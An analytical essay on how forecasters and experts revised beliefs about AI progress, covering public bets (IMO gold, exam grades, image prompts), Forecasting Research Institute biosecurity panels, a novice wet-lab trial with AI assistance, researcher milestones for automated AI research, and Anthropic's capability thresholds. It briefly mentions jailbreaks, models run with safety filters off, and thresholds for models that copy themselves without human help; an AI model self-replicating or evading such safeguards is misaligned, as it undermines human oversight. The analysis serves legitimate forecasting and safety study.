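The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were looking for a case where their models of AI progress gave different predictions. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps and thought the future was hard to predict. Christiano expected smoother progress that people could partly forecast from trends.

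*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually problem 6. They staked no money, but if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning that observers should double the weight they gave his view relative to Christiano's.

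Christiano also wrote down how his own beliefs would change. Gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities) from 30% to 50%. Silver or bronze would change neither. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, both probabilities would rise by less.

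The terms were still open to dispute. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard, which was not enough for Yudkowsky to win. Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* then disagreed about whether it would count if a newer model solved the 2024 problems after the contest. Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. The deadline was also ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's version required an AI built before the July 2025 contest.

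Before the contest, Christiano posted detailed rules for when he would concede. The AI system would have four and a half hours for each day's problems and get no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He added that it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory based on a later attempt at the 2025 problems, and that this would mean they had been predicting different events.

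That concession proved unnecessary. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Two days later Google announced that its model had also reached gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that Google's model had the same score and had solved the same five problems. Christiano lost on gold, but both models failed on problem 6, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen. A commenter on his original post reported that the market had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

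### How much one result should count

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so anyone comparing their models should double the odds on Yudkowsky's:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

If no AI had won gold, those odds would have shrunk by a factor of 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91.

| Belief in Yudkowsky's model beforehand | After gold | After no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
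| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

An observer who started at 10% would need about seven independent results of this strength to reach 90%. Both men had thought gold unlikely, though Yudkowsky had given it a higher probability. Most members of the forecasting panels that considered the same event had also thought it unlikely.

Even doubling the odds is probably too much, because it assumes that the 8% and 16% followed from the two men's models, when each had given the question only a little thought. One commenter proposed a factor of 1.05 instead of 2, which would move an observer from 50% to 51%. Christiano agreed that a small update was reasonable. He had never worked on theorem proving, the field had almost no trend to extrapolate, and little money had gone into it, so the bet barely tested his belief that progress is smooth where investment is heavy.

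His own promised updates were larger. Moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, and moving from 30% to 50% slightly more than doubles them. A current probability should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is, so he should also have expected to drop from 25% to about 23.7% if four contests passed without a gold.

It isn't clear whether he made the updates, since neither man appears to have published revised estimates after the result. But Christiano had already discussed his error before the 2025 contest. He wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He recalled that in 2021 he had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week, after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. He thought "a desire for consistency" with his first answer had kept his final number too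 low. Stating his view in public made him easier to hold to account, but it may also have made his forecast worse.

Epoch AI gave a reason to discount the medals. In 2024 AlphaProof, one of Google's specialised systems, had solved a problem harder than any of the five that the language models solved in 2025. Christiano could fairly use this argument, because he had warned in 2022 that an AI might win gold in a year when most of the problems happened to suit machines. But he had mainly expected such a gold to come from a traditional theorem prover. General-purpose language models writing ordinary proofs were a less likely route on his account, so the method should have surprised him more than the medal did.

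### Caplan and Barnett on university exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had won every public bet he had settled over nearly two decades. When ChatGPT earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, he took this as a sign of hype. He estimated that new technologies end up "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at least 95% of the time, and said that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

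Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet against Caplan. By 30 January 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which could take each exam once. Caplan would grade the answers as if a student had written them, and Barnett would win if the AI got an A on at least five. Barnett agreed to pay $500 in advance, in January 2023.

Three months after the bet, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan reported this "to my surprise and no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, and said the score would have been the fourth-highest in the class. His subtitle was "When the answers change, I change my mind." Barnett graded GPT-4 himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, but he was not yet sure it could win the bet, because the margin was small.

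Caplan first attributed the result to contamination, since he had put the exam on his blog, but friends who knew the field told him there was no new training data. A later test was more convincing because it used an exam he had written for autumn 2023. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. Caplan introduced this result with the biblical story of doubting Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched Jesus's wounds.

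Caplan tested his excuse instead of relying on it, and he acknowledged the change nearly six years before the deadline. But the two men do not appear to have announced a formal settlement, and the terms require six good exams, not two.

As for his general scepticism, suppose he began with a 5% probability that AI would live up to its promises, and thought an A this early was five times as likely if it would as if it wouldn't. He should then have raised his probability to about 21%. He could still think the hype would probably fail, but he could no longer cite the D as evidence of that, or rely on a 95% base rate of failure without adjusting it for the A.

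### Alexander and Vitor on image generation

The blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor bet on whether image generators would gain a more specific ability, combining the things named in a prompt correctly. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw each thing but often put them together wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of a fox. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. Vitor thought DALL-E 2 made these mistakes because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level AI.

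Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms, which they agreed in June 2022 for $100. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts:

1. in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
2. in oils, a man looking at a cat in a top hat, inside a factory
3. as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
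4. as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on
5. as pixel art, a farmer holding a red basketball inside a cathedral

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
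| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3, later cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

In September 2022 Alexander, who eventually won the bet, made the worst departure from its terms by declaring victory on his own reading of the images in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen asked professional raters at his data-labelling company, Surge, to check. The raters accepted only the cat. In one image the bell looked more like a globe, and in another the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. Outsiders also expected a win too soon: forecasters in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*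 (2022) put the chance of success in 2023 at 90%, but Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, ruled that the models had failed.

Vitor said he had realised soon after making the bet that counting only the best of ten images made it too easy, but that he would not try to pull out. His concern was reasonable, since a model that draws each scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three prompts out of five. But GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, which is much stronger evidence than the terms required.

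Vitor conceded in 2025 but complained that Alexander had slightly altered the terms to suit the models' limitations, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed it again, all without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

The argument over what the win meant continued without Vitor. Alexander took the win as support for his view that "real understanding" is pattern-matching at a deeper level. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. GPT-4o failed four times in a row on his prompt for a line of five characters, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Marcus also suspected that the five public prompts had entered the training data. Alexander replied that the model did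 equally well on new prompts of similar difficulty, and that he had already admitted it failed on much harder ones.

Marcus had told Alexander in June 2022 that success on particular prompts would not show a general ability, so he was not changing his standard after the fact. He also made a new prediction, that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The result is a bigger problem for Vitor's theory that the prompts required a human-level intelligence, because GPT-4o succeeded on them and plainly was not one. Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's theory of chess in much the same way. Someone could defend Vitor's theory by saying that "truly solving" the problem means handling prompts of any complexity, but Vitor had accepted these five as a fair test.

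### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

Gary Marcus has a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
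- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from talking to a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre
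- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. A panel that both men accept will have broad discretion in judging. It can count a task that nobody has attempted if the panel thinks AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten completely separate systems would not count.

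If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. But both men have pledged to donate their own sums whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charity. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

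More usefully, both agreed in writing beforehand that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" part of artificial general intelligence. Alexander and Vitor had not agreed on what a win would mean, so Marcus could reject the large conclusion Alexander drew.

The bet is still open, with about 13 months left, and the judges do not appear to have ruled publicly. Early in 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that forecast is too old to reflect the current odds. Even if AI does all the other tasks, Brundage needs at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks to win. AI has now solved several major open problems in mathematics, so the judges may have to decide whether a proof can count as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, and how much human help is too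 much.

They have already had to revise one task, proof conversion, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. They limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and required the AI to get all 20 papers in a test right. They left open how many extra pages of background the AI might need to read. This changed the standard, but they published the change with a reason, long before the deadline.

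### Aaronson's admission without a bet

In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said, without betting on it, that human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away and that his "uncertainty was in the exponent". When critics on Twitter brought this up in December 2023, he replied in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong and that he went over the mistake every day.

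In his defence, Aaronson argued that hardly anyone had foreseen what larger neural networks would do. Yudkowsky had not either; he had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have let him predict the results. In 2014 he had wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, but assumed the experts had a good reason.

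But he had changed his mind during the pandemic, well before the critics found the podcast, and had acted on the change by taking a two-year position at OpenAI to work on AI safety. No bet required him to do this, and it was a far bigger commitment than $100. He also said that he had not made up reasons why the new systems did not count.

He concluded that he had been wrong to treat ignorance as a reason to expect little change, and to put the burden of proof only on people who predicted something dramatic. A literal reading of his own phrase supports him. Spreading uncertainty evenly across the exponent, from one year to 10,000, puts a quarter of the probability in the first ten years and half in the first hundred. Someone who believed that in 2009 would have had good reason to prepare.

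Aaronson asked his readers whether they had done any better. Ernest Davis, who had helped develop the Winograd Schema Challenge, answered that in 2010, 2016 and even 2019 he had not foreseen the boom. He still put the chance of an AI-driven apocalypse within 200 years below 1%, though he added that his predictions clearly "aren't worth much."

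## Expert panels asked before and after the event

Aaronson and Davis had to judge their old expectations from a podcast or from memory. A panel survey avoids this problem by recording each person's forecast before an event, and its organisers can ask the same people the same question afterwards. It also includes people who would never make a bet or write an essay about having been wrong. Panel surveys are the best available measure of how experts update, although organisers have not always asked the second time.

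### A virology test as a warning sign

The clearest warning sign comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked the panel to suppose, in turn, that AI had one of 13 abilities by early 2026. If AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

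The test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The questions are hard even for specialists. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent AI model, experts score 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images. The report treats the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

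Someone who held both the 0.3% and the 1.5% estimates must have thought the sign unlikely to arrive by early 2026. If she gave it a 20% chance, that case alone would contribute 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%, her entire estimate, and she would have to believe there was no risk otherwise. If she gave it a 10% chance, her estimate of the risk without the sign would be

(0.3% − 0.1 × 1.5%) / 0.9 ≈ 0.17%

The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to what any one expert believed. But it fits the panel's median forecast that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030.

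*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that by April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top-performing virologists. The researchers ran the comparison with the biosecurity group SecureBio because the panel had attached so much risk to the result. A post by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, adds that o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. The sign therefore arrived almost a year before the date in the institute's question.

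The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models' weights private and defended the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An expert could therefore have accepted that the sign had arrived and still given a figure well below 1.5%, but only by arguing that most of these safeguards were in place or would be by 2028.

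### The Active Site trial

An AI model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modelled on the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants received no protocol and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

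The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the size of any effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

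The results looked better for AI on less strict measures. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were most helpful for growing cells and often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

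Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel of 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
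| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the panel's estimate of 27% had been right, about 21 people with language models would have succeeded instead of four. The virologists were furthest off, though there were only 17 of them. They knew the most about laboratory work but overestimated how well beginners would do at it, even without AI.

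The same panel had put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 members saw the trial results and answered again. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Someone who had predicted the trial correctly would have learned little from it and could reasonably keep their estimate unchanged, but the people it surprised should have moved more. Parry and colleagues separately report the 15 people whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate. Six of them (40%) lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50 (also 40%). These counts give no sign that surprise led to more updating, though they don't show how far each person moved, and 15 is a small group.

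Before the second round, respondents saw one another's forecasts as well as the results, and their estimates moved closer together, so some may have been following the group. Three months of other news may explain why nine people became more worried.

The panel also estimated the outbreak risk under different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. The trial's success rate is a better warning sign than the virology test because it measures what people can do with AI's help. But the forecasters again thought it was distant. They expected 7% of people using language models to succeed in a 2026 trial and only 11% in 2030.

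### Did the experts keep to the 1.5%?

The second panel's first answer is the best evidence about whether experts responded to the virology result. The institute surveyed this panel after learning of the trial in August 2025, so at least four months had passed since o3 matched the virologists. If experts in general had accepted the earlier conditional claim, the median should have been near 1.5%. Instead it was 0.3%, the same figure the first panel had started with, and three-quarters of the forecasters gave 1% or less.

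The trial cannot explain that first answer, because the panel did not yet know the result and expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate. The definition of an outbreak does not explain it either, because the second panel's definition was broader than the first's and should have raised the estimate. It counted any outbreak that killed 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage.

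But the panels consisted of different people, and opinions about this risk vary widely. The middle half of the second panel's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Nobody asked the second panel for an estimate before o3's result. If its members would have said 0.06% then, their later answer of 0.3% was a fivefold increase, as large as the one the first panel predicted for itself. Some may also have thought that safeguards had reduced the risk, since Anthropic had introduced new protections against biological misuse in May 2025.

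The later fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is even weaker evidence about the 1.5%. By then the forecasters had evidence that novices gained less from AI than expected, which was a good reason to lower their estimates. An expert from the first panel could reasonably have raised their estimate to 1.5% after the virology test and then lowered it most of the way back after the trial.

The Forecasting Research Institute could settle much of this by asking the original 68 people again, but it does not appear to have done so. Its newer project, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), has AI models forecast biological and other risks every week. This makes it much easier to repeat questions, but it tracks the models' forecasts, not the views of the experts who named the sign.

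METR's post on the trial, by its senior co-author Luca Righetti, makes the best case for treating the virology test as a weak sign. He points out that benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill, and that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat because of the trial's results. But he also writes that companies had been using AI's poor results on such benchmarks to help rule out danger. Anyone who was reassured by poor results has to be at least somewhat worried by good ones. Consistent with this, Righetti concludes that benchmarks can no longer clearly rule out danger, and that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

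He also warns that the trial may have underestimated how much AI can help a novice. Many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped the models diagnose it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial tested only novices, so its reassuring result is little evidence of what AI could do for a team of experts.

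### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute shows who was right about AI, but not who changed their mind. In 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, the first whose answers became known. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, and both the experts and the superforecasters had thought the actual results unlikely.

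| Result that occurred | Probability from experts in the field | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' 8.6% for olympiad gold was close to the 8% that Christiano had given in his bet with Yudkowsky. They had given it almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had, so the medal should shift an observer's trust towards the experts' view of AI progress. If all four results were independent, the combined factor would be

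(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

The four errors are not independent, because one mistake about how fast language models would improve could produce all of them. The proper factor is therefore much smaller than 65, but anyone who had relied on the superforecasters for AI forecasts still had good reason to rely on them less.

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with the long-term risks of catastrophe they had forecast in 2022. The correlations were close to zero, meaning that better forecasters were about as worried as the others.

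That finding has two limitations. First, many of the questions were about slow-moving subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, where assuming that nothing would change worked well. Individual participants could not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. A person could therefore earn a good overall score by expecting little change, even though that approach did badly on AI. Second, forecasting a test score is only part of forecasting a catastrophe, which also depends on what people do with the technology and whether safeguards work.

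The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so it is at least clear whose judgment decides the answer. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute could learn more about how forecasters change their minds if it also asked them for new estimates of the long-term risks, since so far it has compared their accuracy only with their original estimates.

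### The same question nine months later

The institute did repeat a question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, it had asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

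The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares these answers with new ones from April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose less, from 7.18 to 7.25.

This question had no warning sign attached, so neither group had committed to changing its forecast by a particular amount. Still, both groups raised their forecasts, which suggests that they saw more AI progress in the intervening months than they had expected. The superforecasters' forecasts rose about twice as much as the experts', closing roughly half of the gap between the groups. That fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more and so had more to correct.

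Small average changes can hide larger individual ones. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, but one point is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Over the nine months, another 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Experts most often chose "technology of the century" as the likeliest outcome both times, and the share who did so grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

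The same wave asked for forecasts of the time horizon, METR's measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already within the range of those forecasts. The experts nevertheless gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century. Only asking that question again would show whether the faster progress has changed their minds.

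Later waves have not provided one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts in the ninth wave gave a catastrophe linked to AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, had new questions about health, wealth and happiness. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* does include conditional forecasts from that wave that researchers could revisit. For example, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 1.65 million if it is slow. By 2030 the institute could check which kind of progress had occurred and ask the same people whether they still held the matching forecast.

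### Milestones that AI researchers named

AI researchers have also named warning signs. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them, from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worry is that AI could develop better AI, which would in turn develop better AI, faster than people could follow. The interviewers often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind, and 22 of the interviews include such evidence or milestones.

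| Milestone | Has it arrived by December 2026? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and coding contests | Yes, before the interviews | Very little |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Probably | How strictly one reads "all correct" |
| Software tasks that take a person 40 hours | Probably, or nearly | How far one trusts measurements of very long tasks |
| Advanced models that companies use only internally | Partly | How many such models there must be |
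| Tenfold help for AI researchers | Probably not | Whether it means researchers' output or the pace of progress |
| Good judgement of research ideas in a new field | Probably not | Which test of judgement one uses |
| A better way of training models, invented by AI | Unclear | What companies disclose about their methods |

The code milestone came from a professor in China, who observed that such a model could rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI. AI agents now write programs much longer than 10,000 lines. But few large programs written by people are free of errors, so a strict judge could deny for a long time that the milestone had been met. The bet between Marcus and Brundage includes a task with the same line count and the same difficulty.

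The participant who named the 40-hour milestone thought reaching it might take another five doublings of METR's time horizon, measured at the 50% success rate METR most often reports. For planning, the participant assumed one doubling every four months, which put the milestone in the spring of 2027. Progress has been faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Although that was still short of 24 hours and very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

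At the same rate of doubling, 12 hours would become 40 hours in about seven months, in the autumn of 2026. It is hard to tell whether it did, because there are few tasks that long and METR often has to guess how long a person would need for them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these abilities as getting harder to measure.

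The milestones about judgement look further away. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and many expected the second to be harder for AI. One wanted to see models get better at evaluating ideas in fields they had not trained on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's tests of related skills. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that the participant's milestone is still some way off, although the tests differ slightly from what the participant asked for.

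Another participant would look for AI that gave researchers a tenfold boost. METR has estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The twofold estimate is for the company's overall progress, which could speed up much less than individual researchers' coding, because a researcher who writes code ten times as fast may still have to wait for computers to run the experiments. In 11 of the interviews, participants named computing power as a possible bottleneck.

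The estimate changed some forecasters' minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. They had helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that gave dates for each stage of AI progress, and found that this speed-up had come five months earlier than in the scenario. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. All of the forecasters now thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They could respond within days because they had already written down how fast they expected progress to be. The update is still only as reliable as METR's estimate, and would be much less justified if the true figure were 1.3.

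Several people Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that milestones could work as red lines that trigger a major response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it stands for. The virology test had this problem because it was easy to score but did not measure laboratory skill. One company researcher expected AI to cross a fixed limit without much happening, which would make the limit look silly in hindsight. Participants who disliked red lines often preferred rules requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does.

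Readers can't tell from the published study whether the 25 researchers have changed their views since then. The interviewers promised them anonymity and said they would delete the transcripts when the research was complete. That probably made the researchers more candid about what would change their minds, but it also means that nobody else can ask the professor who wanted 10,000 correct lines what he or she thinks now.

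## Anthropic's capability thresholds

Anthropic bases its safety policy on the red lines that some of those researchers distrusted. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has amended it eight times since. Two of the policy's warning signs have come close enough to test it. One is AI that can help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, and the other is AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

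### The original promise

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic borrowed from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards against misuse, theft or malfunction of a model. Anthropic placed its existing models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy. Version 2.0, in October 2024, separated the danger from the safeguards, using "capability threshold" for the level of AI ability that acts as the warning sign and keeping "ASL" for the safeguards.

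Anthropic promised not to go past a threshold without the matching safeguards. This implied that if its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to pause until the safeguards caught up. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

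The 2023 policy also had an escape clause for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked disaster. Later versions broadened the clause. If another developer passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It could also amend the policy at any time with its board's approval.

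Anthropic's 2023 policy treated early signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help as a reason to move to ASL-3. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that such abilities "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time the company built models at the current one.

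There were also small lapses in the first year. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Version 2.0 then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible, but the change also allowed such delays.

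Another change in version 2.0 made the policy stricter. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but the new version required it to make a positive case that each new model was well short of each threshold. An inconclusive result therefore counted against the model. This rule led to the first real use of ASL-3.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for earlier models, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it.

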